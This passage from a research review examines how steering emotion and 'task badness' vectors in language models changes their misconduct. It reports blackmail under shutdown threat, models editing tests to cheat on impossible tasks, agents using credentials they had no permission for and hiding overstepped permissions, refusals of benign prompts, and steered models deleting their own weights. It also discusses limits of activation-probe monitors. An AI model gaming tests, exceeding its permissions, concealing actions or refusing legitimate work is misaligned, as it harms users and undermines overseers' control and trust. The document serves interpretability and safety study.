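| Gemma 4 31B, blackmail | 86% | 89% | 82% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, first programming task | 97% | – | 64% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, second programming task | 41% | 83% | – |
| Gemma 3 27B, several kinds of misconduct | 45% | 41% | – |

*Gemotions* also found that subtracting calm raised blackmail to 91%. The project presents these shifts as evidence that emotion vectors influence the model's behaviour, and it notes that the high starting rate left little room for an increase. That ceiling does not explain the weak result. One way to allow for it is to compare odds:

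odds = p / (1 − p)

where p is the blackmail rate. In Claude, desperation raised the odds from 0.28 to 2.57, or about ninefold. A ninefold increase from Gemma's starting point would have produced a rate of 98%, well above the 89% that the project observed. Calm, meanwhile, had 86 percentage points of room to reduce blackmail and reduced it by four. With 100 trials per condition, each rate has a standard error of roughly three to four points, so none of the steered conditions differs clearly from the baseline. A stronger push might have worked, but as it stands the replication is inconclusive.

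The results from Qwen are the best support from another model. Steering with desperation raised or lowered the cheating rate, depending on whether it was added or subtracted, while a random direction left the rate at the baseline. But subtracting nostalgia, which has no obvious connection with cheating, also lowered the rate on the first task, from 97% to 83%. Subtracting desperation lowered it by 33 points, and perhaps 14 of those came from interfering with an emotion direction of any kind. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also found that a direction for the task going badly reduced cheating more than the desperation direction did.

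Even the positive result did not extend to every task. Desperation steering had no effect on a business assignment where Gemma-4-31B could open and copy a competitor's work, and the instructions left it unclear whether this was against the rules. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that such a state drives cheating only when the model knowingly uses a forbidden solution. This would fit the idea that desperation weakens a rule's influence on the model, since it could not have that effect when the model sees no rule.

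In Gemma 3 27B, steering toward desperation lowered misconduct by 4.0 points, and steering with a random vector of the same length lowered it by 4.2. Jhaveri and colleagues regard this as weak evidence against a causal role for desperation because they steered only weakly. Their misconduct rate also counted quitting, so if desperation made the model cheat more and quit less, the two changes could cancel out.

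## Calm states and destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

The strongest evidence for the view that distress-like states restrain unsafe actions comes from Anthropic's experiment on Claude Mythos Preview. Peaceful and relaxed states made destructive actions more common, while frustration and paranoia made them less common.

The researchers ran the experiment because early versions of the model occasionally acted recklessly to finish a user's task. Typically the model tried to force its way past an obstacle when it should have stopped and asked. The researchers steered one of those early versions. The final version behaved much better. In a simulated test with time pressure and no human to consult, it took a destructive action in 0.3% of runs.

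### Restarting real coding sessions

The researchers began with records of the company's internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent. They selected sessions in which the agent had taken a destructive action, such as overwriting another developer's work or exposing private credentials. They cut off each session just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there, a procedure called resampling.

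Restarting a session at this point makes destructive actions frequent enough to measure, but the resulting rates do not reflect ordinary use. The results also depend on which sessions are chosen. In a separate comparison of this kind, Mythos Preview and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, both took a destructive step in fewer than half of the continuations, and the gap between them depended heavily on which model's sessions were continued. Still, these sessions come from actual work, so there is less reason than in the blackmail scenario to suspect that the model is acting out a familiar story.

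The researchers then steered the model with a large set of directions, including emotion vectors, persona vectors and features from a sparse autoencoder. Persona vectors represent character traits and come from contrasting text that models write while acting out different personalities. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many components, which often correspond to recognisable concepts.

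Three groups of directions reliably changed the model's behaviour. The effect sizes in the last column are approximate values read off a bar chart, as given in *Section 4b*, an online summary of the system card.

| Directions steered | Examples | Thinking before acting | Destructive actions | Difference in destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More | About +4 points |
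| Negative emotions | Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer | About −5 to −6 points |
| Traits of rigour | Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer | About −5 to −6 points |

These differences compare two steered conditions, and neither is the model's ordinary state:

Δ = p(toward) − p(away)

Here p(toward) is the rate of destructive actions when the researchers add a vector, and p(away) is the rate when they subtract it. If adding and subtracting the vector changed the rate by equal amounts, steering toward peaceful or relaxed states would raise the rate by only about two points over the unsteered model. By comparison, desperation steering raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate by 50 points. The steering strengths and starting rates differed, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but the effect on Mythos Preview looks modest.

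Steering a model in any direction can make it behave worse. In May 2026, Anthropic found that steering Claude Opus 4.8 against vectors built from sentences about irrelevant subjects, such as trains, increased misaligned behaviour, though less than steering against the vectors it was studying. Adding and subtracting the same vector should both cause some of this general damage, so subtracting one steered rate from the other removes whatever effect they share. General damage is therefore a poor explanation for the Mythos Preview results, especially since positive and negative emotions had opposite effects.

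It is less clear that valence mattered. "Peaceful" and "relaxed" are pleasant and low in arousal, while frustration and paranoia are unpleasant and fairly high in arousal, so the effect could come from higher arousal making the model more vigilant. Steering with "excited" and "gloomy" would help separate valence from arousal. If valence matters, excitement should increase destructive actions and gloom should reduce them, with the opposite result if arousal matters.

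Arousal alone might not restrain a model. An early version of Mythos Preview found a way to exceed its permissions and then hid what it had done. Anthropic examined the model's activations from when it was devising the plan, using an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words. The descriptions suggested escalating excitement. This is a single case, and the verbalizer can invent details.

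### Emotion readings before unsteered actions

Since steering can push a model into states it rarely reaches by itself, the researchers also examined unsteered transcripts. They compared the steps before a destructive command with the steps before a harmless pause for thought in otherwise similar sessions. Positive emotion vectors were more active before the destructive commands, while negative emotion vectors and traits of rigour were less active.

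*Section 4b* gives these gaps as values of Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the readings:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s

Over the five actions before a destructive command, the gap (d) for positive emotions grew from about 0.25 to 0.6, while the gaps for negative emotions and rigour were between −0.2 and −0.5. If the readings follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.6 means that a randomly chosen destructive case would have a higher positive-emotion reading than a randomly chosen harmless case about 66% of the time. For a gap of 0.25, the figure is 57%. Chance is 50%, so an alarm based on this reading alone would make many mistakes.

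The gaps run in the same direction as the steering results, which makes those results harder to dismiss as a product of artificial doses. But the destructive cases ended in a command and the harmless ones ended in thinking, so the two groups differ in whether the model acted as well as in whether it did harm. Positive readings might precede any confident command, including a safe one. Comparing destructive commands with harmless commands would show whether the readings are linked to harm in particular.

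The readings may also reflect how the work is going. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris points out that human writing tends to describe competent, decisive action in positive terms, whatever the action is. An agent that has just found a way past an obstacle might therefore show positive readings because it has a plan, even if that plan leads it to do damage. However, adding the vectors in the steering experiments changed what the model did, which is evidence that the readings are not purely a by-product.

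### Whether thinking is what prevents the damage

Anthropic found that destructive actions were less likely when the model deliberated in a thinking block, where it can reason before acting. Deliberation seemed to work by making the risks of an action more salient. Anthropic calls the emotion results "somewhat unexpected" and suspects that positive emotion vectors lead the model to act immediately, while negative emotions and rigour lead it to stop and think. It compares the effect of negative states to rumination and a reduced sense of agency in people.

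A simple formula shows what the explanation implies. Let t be the share of continuations in which the model thinks first, b the rate of destructive actions when it does, and a the rate when it doesn't. The overall rate is:

P = t b + (1 − t) a

Suppose the model acts destructively in 40% of cases without thinking and 10% of cases with thinking. Each 10-point rise in the share of cases with thinking then lowers the overall rate of destructive actions by 3 points, so a 5-point fall would require about a 17-point rise in thinking. If steering works only by changing how often the model thinks, the 40% and 10% rates should stay the same, and the ratio between the change in destructive actions and the change in thinking should be equal for every vector, including frustration, paranoia and perfectionism. Researchers could check this with the data they already have.

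Two tests could show more directly whether steering affects destructive actions through its effect on thinking. If it does, steering toward frustration should no longer reduce destructive actions when thinking is switched off, and steering toward relaxation should no longer increase them when the model is forced to produce a thinking block every time. If either effect survived, the emotion vectors would also be working by some other route, perhaps by changing how strongly the model is inclined to finish the task. Anthropic reported neither test. It showed that steering moves thinking and destructive actions in opposite directions, which is consistent with the mechanism but doesn't establish it. The suggestion about a reduced sense of agency has even less support, since the experiment did not measure the model's sense of control.

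The result also depends on the length of the continuations. If a continuation ends after the model's next step, a pause to think counts as harmless even when the destructive command would have followed, so some of the measured benefit could be only delay. Running every continuation to the end of the task would show whether the model avoided the command or just issued it later.

A model can also take fewer destructive actions without becoming more careful. In July 2026 Anthropic described a test in which the right response to a confusing fault was to leave a healthy machine alone. Claude Opus 4.7 scored better than the newer Claude Mythos 5 because it was more reluctant to act, not because it investigated more thoroughly. Frustration could have reduced Mythos Preview's destructive actions in the same way. The simulated test that the final model passed also counts failures to make a reasonable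 attempt, such as giving up at the first difficulty, so giving it to steered models would show whether frustration improves their judgement or just makes them do less.

The results for rigour suggest that an agent can show restraint without distress. Being analytical isn't unpleasant, yet steering toward rigour had the same effect as steering toward frustration. Training seems to have increased rigour rather than distress. When Anthropic compared the pretrained model with a later version on the same text, emotion readings were mostly similar, but rigour readings were higher in the later version. This is consistent with the model having learned during training to deliberate before acting. However, the researchers found it hard to trace changes in behaviour to particular internal directions, partly because the effect of steering along a given direction often changed during training.

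### How a signal of danger can promote or prevent an act

In one session from the same investigation, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the result. The model lacked the credentials to do so, so it looked for credentials it had no permission to use. It did this even though a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout the session, most strongly when the model suggested its riskiest step. Features for persisting after failure and for trying another approach were also active. The researchers speculate that the model's drive to reach the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk.

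Strongly amplifying the feature for unsafe code made the model stop, flag the task as unsafe and refuse to continue. According to *Section 4b*, the share of continuations in which it kept up the forbidden search fell from about 90% to nearly zero, while refusals rose to about 100%. Subtracting the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model didn't consider the forbidden search at all and worked on the task by ordinary means.

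In some other settings, moderate amplification made the unwanted act more common, and refusal took over only at higher doses. Anthropic's explanation is that such a feature carries both the idea of the act and a sense that the act is bad. A little amplification mainly brings the idea to mind. More of it strengthens the negative association until the model refuses. This can be written as:

P(act) = s(1 − r)

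where s is the chance that the model considers the act and r is the chance that it refuses after considering it. Some invented values show how the two effects combine.

| Steering on the feature | s | r | P(act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracted | 0.05 | 0 | 5% |
| None | 0.40 | 0.10 | 36% |
| Moderate amplification | 0.70 | 0.20 | 56% |
| Strong amplification | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5% |

The first and last rows have the same rate of misconduct, but one agent never thinks of the act, while the other recognises it and refuses. The formula may also explain why moderate amplification did not increase the search for credentials. The model was already searching in about 90% of continuations, so there was little room for an increase.

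The researchers connect this pattern to emotion because the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative and high in arousal, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The connection is slight, since each of those three had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the feature and so accounts for less than 2% of its squared length. The cause of the model's refusals is probably not simply one of these emotions.

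An internal sense that something is wrong can stop an agent if it is strong enough, but in Claude Mythos Preview it was often too weak without steering. During training, a feature for guilt and shame was active while an early version of the model worked around a missing tool, but the model continued anyway. The researchers worried that rewarding such episodes could teach it to ignore what it represents as wrong. An experiment that steers a feature at only one strength could easily find it harmful even though stronger steering would have made it protective.

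### Explaining the difference from Sonnet 4.5

Calm reduced blackmail and cheating in Sonnet 4.5, but similar states increased destructive actions in Mythos Preview. The two experiments differed in at least five ways, and no published experiment has changed only one of them at a time.

| What differed | Sonnet 4.5 | Mythos Preview | Evidence that it explains the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative states | Desperation | Frustration, paranoia | Indirect, from steering against nervousness in Sonnet 4.5 |
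| Task | A threat of shutdown, or impossible requirements | An obstacle the agent could ask about | None yet |
| Outcome | Blackmail, reward hacking | Destructive actions | Indirect, from changes during training |
| Role of deliberation | The model often reasons its way to the harm | The harm often comes without much thought | Partial, from the association between thinking and fewer destructive actions |
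| Model | An early snapshot | An early version of a more capable model | Some evidence against |

The choice of emotions can explain why the results for negative states differ, since desperation and fear-like states may affect an agent differently. The nervousness result in Sonnet 4.5 suggests that fear-like states may have restrained both models. But "calm", "peaceful" and "relaxed" mean nearly the same thing, so the choice of emotions explains little of the difference for pleasant states.

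A better explanation for the results is that the two experiments measured different kinds of harm. A model can delete the wrong files with one thoughtless command, and pausing gives it a chance to notice the mistake. To blackmail someone, the model has to connect the affair with the shutdown, weigh its options and write a threat, so more thinking gives it more opportunity to plan. Calm could then reduce both the motive for calculated harm and the checking that prevents careless harm.

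This is the most plausible reconciliation, but it is still a guess. If it is right, steering a single model toward calm would make it cheat less on impossible programming tasks but take more destructive actions in sessions like those from Claude Code. It would also mean that forcing a desperate model to think longer would do little to stop it cheating.

Some independent evidence suggests that cheating and destructive actions are separate tendencies. Anthropic took sessions in which the trained model had misbehaved, cut them off before the misconduct, and had both the pretrained and trained models continue them. *Section 4b* interprets the results as showing that training increased cheating on tasks by about 35 points and reduced destructive actions by about 13. The pretrained model is an awkward baseline because it has no clear natural behaviour in a coding session. Even so, training would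 be unlikely to push the two kinds of misconduct in opposite directions if both came from one general willingness to misbehave.

The effect of frustration may also depend on the task. In the toy model of an agent choosing between honest work, a trick and stopping, q was the value of stopping. That value is high when the obstacle is a missing permission and a user is available, because a short answer can let the agent finish the task. It is lower when the task is impossible, because the tests still fail after the agent honestly reports the problem. Frustration could therefore lead an agent to ask the user in the first case and to look for a shortcut in the second. Researchers could test this by steering the same model on two versions of a task, one in which a user can remove the obstacle and one in which nobody can.

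A difference between the models is a less convincing explanation, because desperation readings in Mythos Preview also rose before some reward hacks, similar to the pattern in Sonnet 4.5. This evidence comes from probes rather than steering, so it doesn't show that desperation had the same effect in both models.

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris reconciles the two findings by explaining them through the model's situation instead of its emotions. An agent takes extreme measures when its options narrow, and acts decisively when it has a clear path and the right tools. Peiris considers it significant that paranoia, an emotion, had the same effect as perfectionism, a trait, and suggests that both put the model in a careful, risk-aware context.

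That convergence doesn't favour the situational account over the emotional one, since we would also expect it if anything that makes the model think reduces thoughtless damage. Peiris objects that explaining each kind of misconduct by a different emotion makes the emotional account hard to falsify. The objection applies equally to the situational account, because its proponents can propose a new situation for each result. To explain the results rather than redescribe them, they would have to specify in advance which situations lead to which acts.

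Peiris proposes two tests that could help distinguish between the accounts. One is to run the sparse autoencoder on the failed tasks and see whether features related to cheating become active before the desperation reading rises. If they do, desperation looks more like a by-product. The other is to take emotion readings in the sessions where Mythos Preview hid its misconduct, which Anthropic had analysed with other tools. Flat emotion readings alongside active concealment features would mean that emotion monitoring misses some of the most worrying behaviour. Neither test would explain why calm had opposite effects on the two outcomes, which would require steering a single model and measuring both outcomes.

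### Later system cards

The analyses of model internals in three later system cards do not repeat the experiment. For Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Anthropic steered against representations of being tested, not with emotions. For Claude Mythos 5 in June, it steered against representations of being graded and used emotion probes to flag transcripts for review. For Claude Opus 5 in July, it translated activations into words and reported no steering with emotions.

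The probes on Mythos 5 ran on every training transcript for most of the later stage of training. One for "feeling resigned" flagged a long session that the model decided to wind down, and translations of its activations described fatigue that its text never mentioned. Another, for "feeling bored", flagged a case of reward hacking. Both states are subdued and mildly unpleasant, but only the first case, where resignation came before stopping, fits the view that such states act as a brake. Both examples were hand-picked, and Anthropic warns that the tool that translates activations can hallucinate.

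The later cards also provide some evidence that a model can take destructive actions even when it has noticed the danger. Mythos 5 was more prone to destructive or overeager actions than some recent Claude models, and its activations indicated that it represented such actions as transgressive while taking them. In these cases, more thinking would help only if it made the model give more weight to what it had already registered.

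A case from Opus 5 suggests another cause. A policy had blocked the model from deleting rows in a live database. The model considered handing the operation back to the user but went ahead itself. Just before it acted, its translated activations suggested that it wrongly believed the user had already approved. Such a false belief could lead a calm or a frustrated agent to take a destructive action. Steering toward relaxed states might make these beliefs more common by reducing the checks that would expose them, but nobody has tested this.

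## Internal signals that a task is going badly

An agent whose fixes keep failing is in both a bad situation and a distress-like state, and the two are hard to separate in experiments with emotion vectors. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues looked inside three models for a direction that represents a task going badly, which they call task badness, and then measured how much of it overlaps with emotion.

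### A direction built from everyday failures

The researchers drew up a list of 50 tasks, from tuning a neglected piano to finding a memory leak, and had Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B write short stories and dialogues about them. In some, each attempt does roughly what the character expects and the remaining work shrinks. In others, fixes break something else, old obstacles return and the remaining work grows. Task badness is the difference between the average activations on the two sets:

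v_bad = μ_badly − μ_well

The instructions prohibited emotional language and any statement of how the work was going, and none of the stories involved cheating. A probe trained on examples of cheating may only detect cheating that is already under way. This probe can predict cheating only if a model's response to failure is connected to its decision to cheat.

To check that the direction tracks failure, the researchers showed each model a failed test report, then told it that its fix had now failed for the Nth time and that the test had taken M seconds. The reading rose with N until about the tenth failure and then levelled off. Raising M had no comparable effect, so the direction was not simply responding to larger numbers. In Qwen, the direction made words such as "attempt" and "unable" more likely and words such as "finished" less likely, while the desperation direction made words such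 as "panic" and "helpless" more likely.

### Readings before and after a cheat

Most of the evidence comes from *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark that Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built by altering the tests of existing programming tasks. One test might require a function to return 4 for a given input while another requires it to return 5. The instructions forbid the agent to change the tests, so it can pass only by cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also used competition problems that can be solved honestly. They gave the agent access to a function that returned the answer, but told it to solve the problem itself. Gemma solved those problems honestly, so they instead gave it the business assignment in which it could access a competitor's work.

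One study compared 48 runs in which Qwen cheated on an impossible task with 48 in which it did not. In the cheating runs, the internal signal rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the activations over the ten turns before the first edit to a test file. In the other runs, it rose by 0.2 percentage points over the matching period. The signals in the two groups diverged about five turns before the cheat.

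How well does the rise predict cheating? The researchers used a standard measure called AUROC:

AUROC = P(R_cheat > R_honest)

Here R is the rise in a run's reading from the period ten to twenty turns before the cheat to the last three turns before it. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen cheating run shows a larger rise than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.77, which is better than the separation Anthropic found before destructive commands in Mythos Preview, but if cheating were uncommon, most alarms based on R would still be false. Suppose the rises in cheating and honest runs follow bell curves of equal width, one run in ten cheats, and the alarm goes off in 20% of honest runs. It would catch about 58% of the cheats, and about three in four alarms would be false. A live monitor would do worse because it would have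 to check every turn without knowing when a cheat would occur.

In 73% of the honest runs, the task-badness reading at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated, so no fixed level marked a cheat. But when the typical cheating run cheated, its reading was higher than on 95% of its own earlier turns. A monitor therefore has to compare an agent's current reading with its earlier readings in the same run, which requires a record from the beginning of the run.

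The reading peaked at 6.5% in the turn after the first edit, when Qwen was reasoning about having edited files it was not supposed to change. Over the last three turns it averaged 0.8%, close to the level on solvable tasks, while runs that kept failing ended at 5.6%. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues say that cheating relieved the state. A simpler explanation is that the tests now passed, so the model had no more failures to respond to. Either way, a run that cheated looks like one that went well to anyone who checks the reading only at the end.

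They also worry that rewarding such cheats in training could strengthen the link between accumulated pressure and cheating. This could happen even if cheating brought no relief, because training reinforces an action in the circumstances where it earned a reward, and those circumstances would include a high task badness reading.

The other two models fit the pattern less well. Gemma's reading on an impossible task also rose before it cheated, and the gap between cheating runs and other runs at that point was moderate (d = 0.67). On the business assignment, the groups differed only at the moment of cheating, but most of the agents that cheated had opened the competitor's file after at most one rejection, so failures had little time to accumulate.

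In GPT-OSS, readings were high throughout both cheating runs and honest failures, so the signal could identify a struggling agent but not one about to cheat. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Qwen reasons at length, while GPT-OSS issues one command after another. Yet GPT-OSS sometimes described the process the theory predicts. After 23 failures on one problem, it wrote, "Since I'm required to create solution, but I can't, I might cheat".

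Zhong and colleagues found that letting models resubmit after failed tests raised their average cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. Part of that rise may be due to the extra chances to cheat rather than any change in the models' state.

### Steering task badness up and down

The steering experiments on Qwen used two impossible tasks, and the doses are fractions of the size of the activations.

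| Dose of task badness | Task with 97% unsteered cheating | Task with 41% unsteered cheating |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | – |
| −0.375 | 10% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| 0 | 97% | 41% |
| +0.125 | – | 75% |
| +0.25 | – | 87% |

The effect grew steadily with steering strength, and adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects, which is hard to explain as general disruption. At a strength of −0.25, subtracting desperation left cheating at 64%. Subtracting a direction for difficult tasks that are still progressing left it at 77%, and subtracting one for impossible tasks left it at 80%, so neither difficulty nor impossibility accounts for most of the effect. When the researchers added the directions instead, the gap between task badness and desperation nearly disappeared, with cheating at 87% and 83% respectively.

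These results count against the view that distress-like states restrain unsafe actions, at least for this kind of misconduct. A stronger internal signal that the work was going badly made Qwen more likely to break an explicit instruction, even though it could have reported that the tests contradicted each other.

### Separating mood from the state of the task

To find out whether the emotional content mattered, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split task badness into two perpendicular parts:

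v_bad = m + t

The mood part of the direction, m, is the part that lies in the space spanned by 53 emotion directions, and the task part, t, is the remainder. The mood part accounted for 34% of the direction's squared length and the task part for 66%. In a space of several thousand dimensions, 53 directions would account for only one or two percent of a random vector's squared length, so 34% is a large overlap for stories that contained no emotional words.

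The mood part most resembled the vectors for "desperate", "overwhelmed", "ashamed" and "frustrated", and pointed away from "content", "calm" and "peaceful". The researchers scaled each part to full length and subtracted it at the same strength, 0.25. Subtracting the mood part cut cheating from 97% to 33%, and subtracting the task part cut it to 70%.

It would be easy to conclude that mood does all the work, since 33% is lower than the 39% for the whole direction. But stretching changes the dose. When the researchers subtracted the whole direction at 0.25, the push along mood was only

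0.25 × √0.34 ≈ 0.146

and the push along the task part was 0.25 × √0.66 ≈ 0.203. The whole direction therefore achieved nearly the same reduction with a little over half as much push along mood, which suggests that the task part contributed too. The readings agree. The rise in mood before a cheat had an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.75 for the task part.

The split is also relevant to Peiris's proposal that situations drive misconduct and emotion vectors merely accompany those situations. Emotional content clearly helps to predict and control cheating in Qwen, but "mood" here means anything the emotion vectors can express, which probably still includes some information about situations. The task part is whatever remains, so it too may include unrelated material.

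The mood blend includes "frustrated", which makes it harder to sort emotions into those that provoke unsafe actions and those that restrain them. Steering toward frustration made Mythos Preview take fewer destructive actions, but a blend that includes frustration made Qwen cheat more. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues removed the blend as a whole, so the frustration in it may have had no effect on cheating or even reduced it. They also found that readings for guilt, shame and remorse rose before cheats, so if these states restrained Qwen, they were too weak to prevent those cheats.

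### How a moderate dose differs from a large one

Moderate steering changed how long Qwen kept trying honest fixes. At doses between −0.25 and +0.25, the model always recognised that no honest code could satisfy the tests, though its cheating rate on the first task ranged from 39% to 97%. With task badness subtracted, runs that did not cheat kept submitting honest fixes until they reached the submission limit. With task badness added, the model stopped submitting honest fixes sooner and more often wrote that it was stuck. At both doses, it cheated by editing the test on the grounds that it contained a typo.

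Qwen's stated belief on the most relevant point, that no fix could pass, stayed the same while its conduct changed. This partly answers the objection that steering might change a model's beliefs about its situation instead of its response to it. Qwen's actions are harder to reconcile with that belief, because a model convinced that no fix can pass has little reason to keep submitting fixes. Subtracting task badness made Qwen more stubbornly honest but did not produce the best response, which was to stop and report the problem.

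Some of the benefit may be delay. Unsteered runs that cheated did so at a median of turn 45, while those that still cheated at −0.25 did so at turn 62. If an agent has the same chance h of starting to cheat on every turn, the chance that it has cheated by turn T is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

For a run of fixed length, a fall in P from 97% to 39% means h is about seven times smaller. A run about seven times as long would bring P back to 97%. This is only a rough guide because the real risk grows as failures accumulate, but it shows why a low cheating rate in short runs is weak evidence of how often an agent would cheat if left to work for days.

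Large doses appeared to succeed, but for a bad reason. At −0.5 the model never cheated, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even immediately after a message that it had failed. In runs without cheating, the model pointed out the contradiction in 99% of its replies to a rejection at −0.25, 54% at −0.375 and 10% at −0.5. The 10% cheating rate at −0.375 is therefore also suspect, since at that dose the model often failed to mention the fault in the tests.

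Ordinary capability tests would give little warning. At −0.5, scores fell by 5.8 points on school mathematics problems and by 3.7 points on a broad knowledge test. The model still solved the solvable version of the same coding task in all 20 attempts. On a solvable task, an agent that believes it has passed is usually right.

*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* had warned of this outcome, arguing that moving a failing model toward the internal state of a successful one may teach it that it is succeeding. A good intervention would change only the model's excessive reaction to failure, not its ability to register that it is failing. The moderate dose on Qwen came fairly close to this, but the doubled dose no longer separated the two.

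### Other models and ordinary levels

Steering changed cheating in the same direction in Gemma as in Qwen. On an impossible task, adding task badness raised cheating from 42% to 56%. Subtracting it lowered cheating to 31%, and subtracting twice as much lowered it to 20%. Random directions that matched the natural variation along task badness had no significant effect. On the business assignment, neither adding nor subtracting task badness changed cheating significantly, as was also the case with desperation.

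In GPT-OSS, subtracting the task-badness direction lowered the use of the forbidden answer function from 18.7% to 4.0%, but the effect wasn't specific to task badness. One random direction left the rate at 18.7%, while another lowered it to under 1%, tripled the length of the model's output and raised honest solutions to 60%. The result therefore failed under the rule the researchers had fixed in advance. GPT-OSS seems to cheat less when anything makes it reason for longer. This is close to the braking view, except that no negative state was needed. Adding task badness didn't increase the model's cheating.

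Even in Qwen, the natural rise before a cheat was only about a tenth of an effective dose, but the results allow a rough estimate of its effect. On the second task, a dose of 12.5% of activation size raised cheating from 41% to 75%, which multiplies the odds by about 4.3. If the log-odds change in proportion to the dose, the natural rise of 2.3 points would raise cheating from 41% to about 48%. That effect is modest for one run but considerable across thousands. The true effect could be larger, because the researchers steered at a single layer while the natural state is present at many.

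Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that such misconduct should be most likely late in long runs of repeated failure. Their data support this for Qwen and to some extent for Gemma. They cite the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as a possible case.

### An axis of doing well and doing badly

Two related lines of research found signals whose effects look more like restraint. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained language models to move through a maze of emoji. To study reward with as few emotional associations as possible, they used office items. Landing on a ruler earned a reward, a card index brought a penalty and a receipt was neutral. They then extracted one vector from choices that led to the reward and another from those that led to the penalty. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, forming what the researchers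 call a functional welfare axis.

Steering toward the penalty end produced negative self-reports, uncertainty, refusals and excessive backtracking, in which a model repeatedly reverses its own reasoning. Steering toward the reward end had the opposite effects. These persisted when the researchers swapped which emoji earned the reward, and the vectors also worked in models that had no exposure to the maze. Reward training therefore seems to draw on a sense of success and failure that models already have. The axis also tracked whether answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions were correct, and *How's it going?* reports that this held among answers given with similar confidence.

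On the braking view, a negative state should produce more doubt and more refusal. But as Jhaveri and colleagues note, the prompts that the steered models refused were benign. Like the false alarms in Zhou's building inspections, these refusals are not evidence of better judgement. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* treats the refusal of harmless requests as a pathology to remove, although the same disposition might occasionally stop an agent from doing damage.

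### The value axis

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a model's estimate of whether its current approach will succeed. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Eventually the player works out the rule. In the next paragraph, the text after the dash comes from a player that has just done what earns approval, and the text before it does not. The value axis is the average difference:

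v = mean over conversations of (μ_after − μ_before)

Readings along this axis in a small model, Qwen3-8B, carried over to quite different tasks. On competition math problems, they were higher when the model said it believed its answer, and they dropped just before it changed course. Steering toward high value made the model less likely to question itself and removed explanatory comments from its code. Steering toward low value made it backtrack more and write long, rambling comments.

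This supports an early step in the braking argument, that a negative state makes an agent think longer. It also resembles the finding in Mythos Preview that peaceful and relaxed states reduced deliberation. However, Jiang and colleagues did not test cheating or destructive actions, and they detected backtracking by searching for phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on", which a model can write without catching a mistake.

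Low value also encouraged exploration, which can be unsafe because the next thing an agent tries may be forbidden. Several of the results could be reconciled if negative states mainly make an agent less committed to what it is doing, since their effect would then depend on whether that is honest. Qwen was trying honest fixes on the impossible tasks, so giving them up led to cheating. Mythos Preview was often about to force its way past an obstacle, and being less committed to that gave it a chance to stop. No experiment has tested this explanation, which predicts that steering a model toward task badness just before a destructive command would make the command less likely, even if the same steering makes the model more likely to cheat.

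The signals are not interchangeable, which is one reason for caution. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt the value axis in Qwen3.6-27B, its cosine similarity with the task badness direction was 0.00, and neither direction classified the other's examples better than chance. The rebuilt axis also performed worse than the original on its own kind of test (an AUROC of 0.71, compared with over 0.95 in the smaller model), so a better version might show more overlap. For now, "the model represents the task as going badly" could refer to at least two unrelated measurements, one of which has a demonstrated link to cheating.

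Training can also change what a model registers as going well. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to pick a particular word, such as "keyboard", from a list. The share of trials in which that word had the highest value reading rose from 21% to 36%. When they told some of these models to use the favoured word in naming their functions and variables, the models wrote code with fewer comments, as they did when steered toward high value. The word made them act more confidently even though it had no bearing on the quality of the code. If training rewards an agent for passing tests by any means, cheating might also come to produce a high value reading, and the agent would then have less reason to question it.

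## Pain directions and the loss of harm avoidance

When Tagliabue and colleagues steered models along a direction for pain, the models did harm without gaining anything from it, unlike an agent that rewrites a failing test to get a pass. They deleted a user's photos, or their own weights (the numbers that make up the model), when they could have turned on a lamp instead. The result favours the view that distress-like states provoke unsafe actions, but it is an odd case, and most of the argument since has been about why the models do it.

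An earlier version of the paper had a title ending in "act to relieve it". The researchers changed this to "act on it" after further controls undermined the idea of relief. The figures here come from the version of October 31, 2026.

### What the pain direction responds to

The researchers wrote 200 sentences. Half describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain (such as sustained confusion or repeated failure). The other half are controls that share one property with pain, such as fear or bodily sensation. The pain direction is the difference between the average activations on the two halves. In all 25 models, it separated pain from the controls on held-out sentences, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 1.00. Sentences about painless injuries scored below the pain sentences but above the other controls, so the direction also reflects injury to a small degree.

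The team then measured the pain direction in 420 short conversations. The average reading was 0.43 standard deviations above the overall mean when the user mistreated the model and 0.60 below it when the user was suffering, which was lower than in ordinary chat. Fear readings were higher when the user was suffering than when the user mistreated the model. Gaslighting and repeated rejection of the model's work produced the highest pain readings, while threats of shutdown registered mainly as fear.

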